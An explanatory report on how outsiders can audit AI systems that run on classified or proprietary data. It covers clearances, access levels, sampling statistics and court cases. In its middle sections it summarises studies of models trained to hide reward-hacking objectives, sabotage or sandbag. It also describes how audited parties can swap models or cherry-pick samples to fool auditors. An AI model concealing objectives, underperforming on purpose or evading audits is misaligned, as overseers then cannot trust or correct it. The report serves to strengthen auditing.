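# Auditing AI systems that run on secret data outsiders cannot inspect

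## What is secret, who holds it and what an audit must show

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone other than its developer or operator checks whether a stated claim about the system is true. The claim might be that a model refuses to help design weapons, that its developer kept medical records out of the training data, or that it finds nearly everything it should find. Checking these claims requires access, and some of the systems with the most at stake give outsiders almost none. Military and intelligence agencies run models on classified networks, some of which are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to the software's supplier. Companies guard their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and usually their training data and internal test records.

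Legislators, commanders, regulators and customers still have to make decisions about these systems, and must act on an audit's result without seeing the evidence behind it. These people are the relying parties. To serve them, governments can give auditors security clearances, and companies can bind auditors to confidentiality by contract. Government bodies can test models themselves, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, have a legal right to examine records. Newer techniques run the test inside protected hardware or produce a cryptographic proof about it. Incident reports reveal some of the problems that testing missed. Which of these methods can work depends on what is secret and from whom.

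### Four kinds of secret

| Secret | Who holds it | Whom the holder keeps out | Who can lift the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified data and uses | A government agency | Anyone without a clearance and a task that requires access, sometimes including the supplier | The government |
| Trade secrets, such as weights and training data | The developer | Competitors, the public and often the customer | The developer |
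| Personal records | The agency, hospital or company that collected them | Anyone without a lawful reason to look | In principle, each person in the records |
| Sealed test data | The auditor | The developer above all | The auditor, at the cost of the test's value |

In the United States, officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its release could harm national security. They classify uses as well as data, since the fact that an agency uses a model on one country's communications can be more sensitive than any single message. A security clearance is the government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what an assigned task requires. Companies can hold clearances too. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude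 models, a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and the company still cannot see what the military does with Claude.

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that let an auditor see the secret without a confidentiality agreement would risk losing that protection. With model weights, the practical danger is probably greater than the legal one, because anyone who copies the file has the product.

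A company can choose to disclose its model's weights, and a government can declassify a document, but a hospital cannot waive its patients' privacy, and an agency cannot waive the privacy of people whose messages it has collected. These categories of secret can also overlap. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, so if an agency trains a company's model further on classified messages, it must treat the new weights as classified as well as a trade secret. The weights may also contain private information about the people in those messages.

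Sealed test data are questions or records that an auditor keeps from the developer, because a developer that sees them in advance can tune its model to them, and a good score then means little. Running the test creates a mutual privacy problem, because the questions and the model's weights have to be brought together somewhere. If the auditor sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and if the developer sends the weights to the auditor, the auditor can copy them. The two sides can settle this by contract. The auditor accepts black-box access (permission only to send the model inputs and read its outputs), and the developer promises not to keep the questions, though the auditor may have no way of telling whether the developer kept that promise. When the test data belong to an intelligence agency, the problem involves three parties, and the auditor may have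 no right to see either the data or the weights.

### When the supplier is an outsider too

Even a model's developer may not know what the model is doing on a classified network. A lawsuit has made public an unusual amount of detail about one such case.

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partners' platforms. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the company refused to replace those limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and the department designated it a supply chain risk and moved to exclude its products. The department's case included a technical concern that Anthropic might disable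 or alter Claude during a military operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In its brief of 22 April 2026 to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said that once Claude is on the department's classified systems, the company cannot access it, see how anyone uses it, change it or switch it off, so it can influence the model only before deployment.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the parallel case, gives more detail. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. The deployed model is static. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and the department has to accept it as a replacement. Claude Gov includes a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts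 or the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

Anthropic's account deserves some suspicion because the company gave it in its own lawsuit and stood to gain from having no control. But the government offered no evidence against it, and by August had backed away from its claim of back-door access. An auditor could therefore obtain every weight and internal record Anthropic holds and still learn nothing about whether the department keeps to the two limits.

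The department also lacks information about the models it uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote its risk memorandum, warned that it would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors. At the appeals court's hearing in May, the argument turned to restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer disputed the suggestion. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operations, it and the cloud providers run their own evaluations, sending prompts that mimic real work and comparing the answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain why such testing would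 miss hidden biases, which is a fair criticism. Whether behavioural testing can catch them is a harder question, and the answer depends on how much access the tester has.

The courts split on the law. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, applying a different statute, ruled 2-1 for the department, which in the majority's view "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority answered the point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,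 which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The remark about amber matters to auditors whoever wins, because an audit covers one version of a model and the customer will want the next one.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different position. The company published it on 28 February 2026, the day after reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. Its three red lines forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI said it would deploy only through the cloud, run its own "safety stack" around the model, and keep cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers involved. It wrote that this architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed",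 partly by running and updating classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort a model's inputs and outputs into permitted and forbidden.

The two companies' statements are compatible because they describe different deployments. Anthropic hands over a finished model and has no role in running it afterward, while OpenAI keeps operating software around its model after delivery. Claude also runs on cloud providers' systems, so the cloud alone does not explain the difference. The important differences are who runs the monitoring and who can read its output.

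OpenAI's claim should still be discounted somewhat, because the company was defending a controversial deal and describing what the arrangement would make possible before any record of verification existed. A classifier can read a prompt and an answer, but it will often have trouble detecting what an officer does with the answer afterwards. The wording that OpenAI added on 2 March forbids systems to be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, so a violation depends on intent, which is also hard to detect. The agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. "Independently" here means only independently of the Pentagon, since OpenAI is itself a party to the contract, and a member of Congress who wanted to rely on the result would have to take OpenAI's word for it.

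### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gave the wider problem its best-known name, the "double black box". In an essay for Just Security, she writes that national security decision-making was a black box before AI arrived, because it is classified, the congressional committees that oversee it have small staffs and limited expertise, and courts mostly defer to the executive. AI systems are black boxes in another sense, because neither users nor programmers can generally follow how a model reached its recommendation. When officials use AI to make national security decisions, overseers cannot see the decisions and the officials cannot fully explain them.

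She argues that secrecy breeds sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, and that AI then makes each of the overseer's existing tasks harder. An overseer judging whether an operation was lawful now has to ask whether the use of a particular tool was lawful. Judging whether a policy was wise requires knowing how good the tool's predictions were. Blame is harder to assign when an algorithm contributed to the error. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel (2025) points out that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. She adds that legislators may never learn that an AI tool produced an intelligence report, and so will not know which failures to investigate.

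Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on covert action law and including reporting duties. Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the model fits. Covert action reporting assumes a discrete event to report, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate the information if they had it.

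Deeks and Patel also disagree about technology companies. Deeks counts them among the possible checks on the executive, but Patel doubts this because the companies promote military AI so eagerly. Later events give some support to both views. Anthropic refused terms it thought unsafe, at great commercial risk, and the department responded by removing Anthropic and turning to other suppliers.

An auditor can count how often a model is wrong without understanding how it works inside. This takes test cases, correct answers and a true copy of the system, and secrecy is the obstacle to getting them. The model's opacity becomes the main difficulty when checking other claims, such as that it contains no hidden restriction or back door, because the concern is behaviour that no test has yet triggered.

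### The rules for secret systems

Until June 2026, the main American policy on national security AI was National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. As Patel describes, it required agencies to make annual inventories of national security AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety, but it did not provide for publishing them. Each agency's AI oversight staff had to report yearly to the agency's head and release unclassified versions of the reports to the "greatest extent practicable". Much of the oversight fell to privacy and civil liberties offices, which Patel judges have historically lacked the access and resources for it. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices, including testing, for high-impact uses. None of these rules gave outside auditors a right of access, but an auditor who was granted access would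 have had an inventory of systems to start from.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for rigorous testing and evaluation and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use within the law. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That provision seems to favour deployments like Anthropic's, where the supplier has no control over the model after delivery. It is not obvious how the provision fits with a safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates at its own discretion. If agencies apply it strictly, suppliers will lose whatever view they have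 of classified use, and outside auditors will lose a source of information. The memorandum does not mention inspectors general or privacy offices. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service.

NSPM-11 left the detailed rules for later. A governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex were both due within 90 days, on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether either has been issued, and the annex could well exist without public notice. The inventory duty under NSM-25 lapsed in June, and if the policy is late, nothing has replaced it yet. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due for internal review by 3 October, with publication only "where appropriate".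 A separate executive order, also from June, covers testing of models more generally.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public or private body. If a police force uses an intelligence tool for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Act's duties on documentation, logging and access for regulators do not apply to excluded systems, so any audit of them has to rest on national law or a contract.

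### The triage model

In an invented example, an intelligence agency intercepts far more foreign messages than its analysts can read. It obtains a general-purpose model from a company and has it adapted on classified intercepts to pick out priority documents, the ones an analyst ought to see. The agency owns the intercepts and the company owns the weights. The adapted model, called the triage model, runs on an air-gapped network. The company claims that the triage model misses fewer than 1% of priority documents, and a legislative committee wants to know whether to believe this before it approves more funding.

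The claim concerns one ratio:

miss rate = priority documents the model failed to flag ÷ all priority documents

A model that flagged every message would have a miss rate of zero, so the claim is useful only with a limit on how much the model flags. If the agency sets such a limit, an auditor who draws priority documents at random and finds no misses needs 299 of them to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would make no errors on 299 documents slightly less than 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). If the auditor finds one miss, the sample has to be 473, and with two misses, 628.

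If one intercept in a thousand is a priority document, a random sample containing 299 of them runs to about 300,000 messages, and a cleared analyst has to read every one. Testing on documents that analysts have already marked as important would take less reading, but analysts found many of those because they were easy to find or because an earlier version of the model flagged them. Such a test would overlook the misses that matter, which are among the messages nobody read.

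So the auditor has to determine whether the test data are representative, using material that only the agency can supply. Last year's intercepts may not resemble this year's, because the people under surveillance change their languages, code words and apps. The agency's own analysts also judge what counts as "priority", and the auditor should find out how often two of them agree.

An audit must also establish **whether the system tested is the one in use**. The company knows which weights it delivered but cannot see what the agency is running. The agency can see that, but may be unable to tell whether the weights are the ones the auditor tested. Even if the weights are identical, the software around the model can change the results. It includes a threshold, the score above which the system flags a message. If an official raises the threshold to spare overworked analysts, the miss rate rises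 even though the model is unchanged.

An audit must also show **whether the testers ran the test honestly**. The company wants the contract and the agency may want the programme, so both may want the model to pass. Either could leave out awkward documents, repeat the test until the model passed, or show the sealed test data to the people who adapt the model. An auditor can rule out much of this by being present for the whole test, but very little from a signed summary.

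The last question is **whether the auditor can publish the result**. The agency may object to releasing even the miss rate, since an adversary could use a breakdown by language to choose which language to write in. There is precedent for withholding the whole evaluation, as one of Maven, the Pentagon's programme for spotting targets in imagery, is classified. The committee's cleared members might see the triage model's miss rate in a secure room, while the public learns only that an audit took place. The public would learn more from an unclassified statement that the model passed, provided it also named the version tested, the threshold and the auditor. The agency would have to agree to release each of those details.

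## What auditors can and cannot find at each level of access

An unclassified statement that the triage model passed its audit would mean little without a description of the auditor's access. An auditor who can only send in messages and read the flags may honestly pass a model that another auditor, able to run computations on the weights, would fail. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each kind of access allows, and concludes that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing which kind the auditor had.

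### From queries to records

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could show about the triage model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The miss rate on documents like those tested | Failures that no test input triggers |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each word | Finer estimates from the same number of queries | Most of the model's internal activity |
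| White-box | Examine the weights and internal activity, and train the model further | Some hidden triggers and suppressed skills | How people built the model and how they use it |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, logs and internal test results, and question staff | Where the threshold stands and whether earlier tests failed | Behaviour that nobody recorded |

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they want on the weights through an interface that prevents copying.

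A black-box auditor who gets a harmful answer has proved that the model can give one, but finding none shows much less, because nobody can try every input. As Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions. Assuming random sampling, an auditor can estimate the triage model's miss rate, because that rate is an average over a pool of documents. Random sampling is almost useless for finding a back door that makes the model ignore any message containing a certain phrase. If one message in ten million contains the phrase, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.003% chance of including it.

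With white-box access, the auditor can search for failures more directly. Gradients measure how the output would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly, and an auditor can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to find out whether it still has dangerous skills. Developers try to remove these skills with extra training, but training on a small number of harmful examples can bring them back.

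Internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can do no more than collect answers that look even-handed. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a small classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones based on the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently, though methods of this kind are still imperfect.

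Other claims are about what the developer did, and the developer's records are better evidence for these than the model is. Suppose a developer claims that it kept medical records out of the training data. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list a grey-box method for checking this, the membership inference test, which looks for signs that a particular record was in the training data. An auditor with outside-the-box access can search the data directly.

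Outside auditors rarely get this much access. In October 2025, they generally had only black-box access to unreleased models, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports some improvement, such as access to models' written reasoning, but still describes access as inconsistent and short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

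The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to address this, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels describe what an auditor receives, while AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence the finished audit deserves.

### A model with a hidden objective

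The best-known experiment on auditors' access is in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). Researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective exploited a weakness in how companies train chatbots. Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers roughly as human raters would, and train the chatbot to score well. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to take advantage of them. Anthropic's researchers produced this fault on purpose, in three stages that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe and partly repeat:

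1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for needless decimal places.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers, leaving a few out.
3. They trained it to resist questions meant to expose the objective.

The finished model also exploited the biases the researchers had left out of the second stage. It had apparently learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, which is more worrying than learning to exploit particular biases.

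The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. They used interpretability tools (which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read), searches of the training data, and attacks on the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find the objective. An auditor with only that access can see the symptoms. In one conversation from the replication, for example, the model writes that July has 31.0 days. But the auditor can't tell the cause from the oddity itself, and a model trained to hide the objective won't explain it. An auditor who can search the training data for decimal places will find documents describing the supposed bias.

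This result is good evidence that access helps, though weaker than the three-to-one score suggests. Only one team went without the weights and data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that team's skill or luck. The researchers had also planted the objective through documents that described it, which made searching the training data unusually productive, whereas a real fault may have no such documents.

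Black-box methods also revealed some information about the biases. The Anthropic researchers reported that this happened in 1.2% of samples when they asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they asked it to continue a third-person description of an assistant. In the replication, which used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, both rates fell to nearly zero after the third stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues still found an internal feature that became active when the Llama model exploited a bias, but they didn't run a contest between teams, so they don't know whether this clue would have been enough for a team to identify the biases.

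In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic later gave the original game to AI agents. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data solved it 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were key to winning, which fits the result with human teams, although Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents.

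### Later auditing games

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison since then, partly supports the opposite conclusion. It used 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

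The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The most successful tool was a black-box one, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. It raised the rate to 58.0%. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat on the models with the strongest training against disclosure.

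Some of the black-box advantage comes from how the researchers made the models. Half had learned their behaviour from documents, and asking such a model to continue a document is a natural way to bring the behaviour out. In one group of these models, the best tool succeeded on 86.6% of runs. In the hardest group, whose models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then strongly trained not to disclose it, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one interpretability tool pointed to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

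Even so, supporters of white-box audits can't dismiss the result, especially since a later study also found little benefit from such tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents given any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents given only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, and a black-box auditor could have settled the question by running the edited prompt. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

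Behavioural testing works well when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts per audit, and a human reviewer identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts. The reviewer found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

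Auditors did much worse when researchers trained models to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two partners. One group prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging). The auditors had 160 person-hours and could query the models and read their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. In a further 80 hours, they could also retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

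Retraining was still the most useful method. Retraining on a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. An auditor may therefore be able to measure how capable a model is without being able to tell whether anyone had disguised its capability. The contest involved only one group of auditors and too few models to give a reliable error rate.

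### What 299 clean documents prove

The miss rate of the triage model is an easier target than a hidden objective, and the figure of 299 documents comes from a short calculation. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly drawn priority documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5% for a model that misses 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

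If the auditor finds no misses in 299 documents, they can reject a miss rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This doesn't mean the company's claim has a 95% probability of being true. Rejecting a miss rate of 0.1% or more would take 2,995 documents with no misses.

The test can also fail good models. A model that misses 0.5% of priority documents easily satisfies the claim, but has only a 22% chance of missing none of the 299. Even a model that misses 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The auditor can choose a larger sample that tolerates a miss or two, but must do so before the test begins, because adding documents after a miss would change the odds of passing.

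A clean result also proves less about parts of the traffic than about the whole. If 5% of priority documents are in one language, the sample will contain about 15 of them. If the model misses none of those 15, auditors can rule out only a miss rate above about 18% in that language. The model could miss nearly a fifth of all priority documents in that language, flag everything else correctly and still keep its overall miss rate below 1%.

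### When the documents or the model are not the real ones

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor samples at random from the agency's real priority documents and the model in use processes that sample.

An auditor without a clearance might test the model on **public substitutes**, such as news reports and social media posts. Suppose the model misses 0.2% of these but 5% of real intercepts, which contain code words and half-finished sentences. If a test of 299 documents allows no misses, the model would pass 55% of the time on public documents but only about once in 4.6 million attempts on real intercepts. Testing more public documents wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the miss rate on public documents.

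Realistic test material is hard to produce even with inside help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well an AI auditor's test conversations could pass for real use. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games the way its work is scored, the realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code from deployment. The measured rate of hacking didn't change significantly, so poor realism doesn't always spoil a result. The danger of unrealistic material is more obvious with intercepts, because the model has to handle the language itself.

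The result is also void if **the agency chose the documents**, because it could run the model first and hand over 299 documents that the model had flagged. Checking that the sample looks typical may not expose this. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied a similar problem in fairness audits, where a company gives the auditor part of its data. They showed that a company can sometimes assemble a sample that meets the legal standard and still passes statistical tests of whether it represents the full dataset. Running those tests requires access to the full dataset, which in their set-up only a supervising authority has.

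An agency can get the same effect by drawing several honest random samples and reporting only the best. A model with a 1% miss rate has a better than even chance of a clean result in at least one of 14 samples. The auditor should therefore draw the sample and keep a record of every run.

Finally, the result is not evidence about the triage model if **another model answered**. Customers of commercial AI services face the same problem, because a provider can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that text alone was often not enough to detect this. Classifiers that they trained to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues suggest specialised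 hardware that can prove which program is running.

Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for partial substitution by scoring each answer against a private copy of the advertised model. The method adjusts for settings that make all the answers slightly more or less predictable, then counts the answers that still look out of place. Each test used 200 requests and cost less than $0.16 in provider charges. The method wrongly flagged none of the 26 honest services more than 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of the answers, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never caught the substitution in one of the other set-ups, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

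This method would be hard to use on the triage model. The auditor would need a copy of the adapted weights, which are classified and a trade secret. The triage model may also return only a flag or a score, which would leave the auditor little text to examine.

An audited party can also wait until the audit is over. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and then switches to another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much harm such a switch can do if the new model has to agree with the old one on every case the auditor checked. They measured fairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and proved that a company can always widen it by at least

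(N − B) ÷ s

where N is the number of decisions the company could usefully reverse, B the number the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. Take a lender with two groups of 1,000 applicants, which approves 500 in one group and 400 in the other. To widen the gap it can approve the 500 it refused in the favoured group and refuse the 400 it approved in the other, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 300 of these decisions, the lender can still widen the gap by 60 percentage points, from 10 to 70.

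That is a worst case, in which the company knows exactly which decisions the auditor checked and can build a model to fit any pattern. With ordinary models, Verma and colleagues measured smaller changes, which larger audits reduced but did not eliminate. They also cite an earlier proof that no black-box strategy beats picking cases at random if a company's models are flexible enough.

Auditors have some defences against manipulated answers. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), recognising such answers requires some prior idea of what honest ones would look like. Verma and colleagues note that this knowledge helps only under certain conditions and offers little protection if the company has it too. With the triage model, the simplest defence is probably to repeat the test without warning on new messages, because the company can't prepare answers to messages the auditor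 hasn't yet picked.

### The case for black-box testing

Despite these weaknesses, black-box testing has advantages. It is cheap enough to repeat after every update, which matters when an audit covers only one version of a model. It also keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Deeper access creates more opportunities for leaks, since even the probabilities of individual words can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for minor updates and low-risk models. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. The results from *AuditBench* also suggest that many auditors would gain more from asking better questions than from seeing the weights.

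Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated and reply that companies can control the risk of leaks. Developers can let auditors work through an interface that prevents copying or in a secure room on site, under confidentiality rules like those financial auditors already follow. A double-blind evaluation would protect both sides, because the tester never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. However, Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format but currently unfeasible, and Casper and colleagues accept that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure.

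Black-box tests require few resources, so it makes sense to run them first and often. Whether they are enough depends on the claim. To check a claim that the triage model contains no back door, the auditor needs access to the weights, and even then may not be able to confirm it. A black-box test is enough to check the claim about missed documents if the auditor can also use the agency's full store of intercepts to draw the sample, and its logs and settings to confirm which model and threshold are in use. Nearly all of that material is classified, so the auditor would need a security clearance.

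## Auditors with security clearances

The most direct way to audit a classified system is to give the auditor a security clearance. The government vets an outsider, lets them into the building and shows them the material its own staff use. Secrecy then no longer limits what the auditor can examine, but it still limits who can become an auditor and what they can disclose afterwards. The government that runs the system usually decides both.

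### From sponsorship to release

To get a security clearance in the United States, an auditor needs a government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, to sponsor them by declaring that a particular task requires access to classified information. If the auditor works for a firm, the firm generally needs a facility clearance as well, which Anthropic took 18 months to obtain. Investigators then look into the auditor's debts, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts, and officials decide whether granting access would be clearly consistent with national security. With rare exceptions, only U.S. citizens are eligible.

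An auditor with a Top Secret clearance still can't see any part of the triage model until the office that runs it agrees that the audit requires access to the intercepts. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. Once on the list, the auditor works in the agency's secure facility, leaves their phone and laptop outside, and can't take notes out of the building. Security staff must approve any test software before it goes onto the air-gapped network, which can delay an auditor who wants to use a new interpretability tool. When the auditor finishes the report, the agency reads it and removes whatever it considers classified.

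| Step | What the auditor needs | Who can stop the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A declared need for access | The agency or contractor asked to sponsor |
| Vetting | A favourable decision on trustworthiness | The officials who grant clearances, who can also revoke them later |
| Need-to-know | Admission to the particular data and system | The office that owns the data |
| Work in a secure facility | A desk, approved software and working accounts | The managers of the building and the network |
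| Review before release | Permission to publish | The agency's classification reviewers |

A single agency could control every step of auditing the triage model, and it could obstruct the audit without openly refusing. It could delay the auditor's clearance, or give the auditor access to the intercepts but not to the logs that record the threshold. The auditor should therefore list every request the agency denied or delayed, and the legislative committee should see that list along with the miss rate.

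The last step places lifelong obligations on the auditor. People who receive access sign a non-disclosure agreement, and many also agree to submit later writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

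American courts offer little help to an auditor who is denied a clearance. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine refit base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because the job required one. The Supreme Court held 5-3 that the federal employment board reviewing his dismissal could not also review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that predicting whether someone might reveal secrets is a job for the agency responsible for protecting them.

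The Court decided only what one board could review under one statute, but lower courts have applied the reasoning much more broadly, and a judge seems very unlikely to order an intelligence agency to clear a particular auditor. Still, in *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, so an auditor who lost access because of race or religion might get a hearing. Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could try requiring agencies to decide on auditors' clearances by a deadline and to give reasons for refusals. A president might well resist such a law as an intrusion on executive power.

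### The Huawei centre

The longest documented audit of this kind examined Huawei's telecoms equipment in the UK. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in the country's phone and broadband networks, and the government worried that flaws in it could let someone spy on or disrupt them. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the company's confidential source code.

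In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this arrangement as self-policing and wanted employees of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to do the work. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments. In 2014 it set up an Oversight Board for the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, came to chair the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

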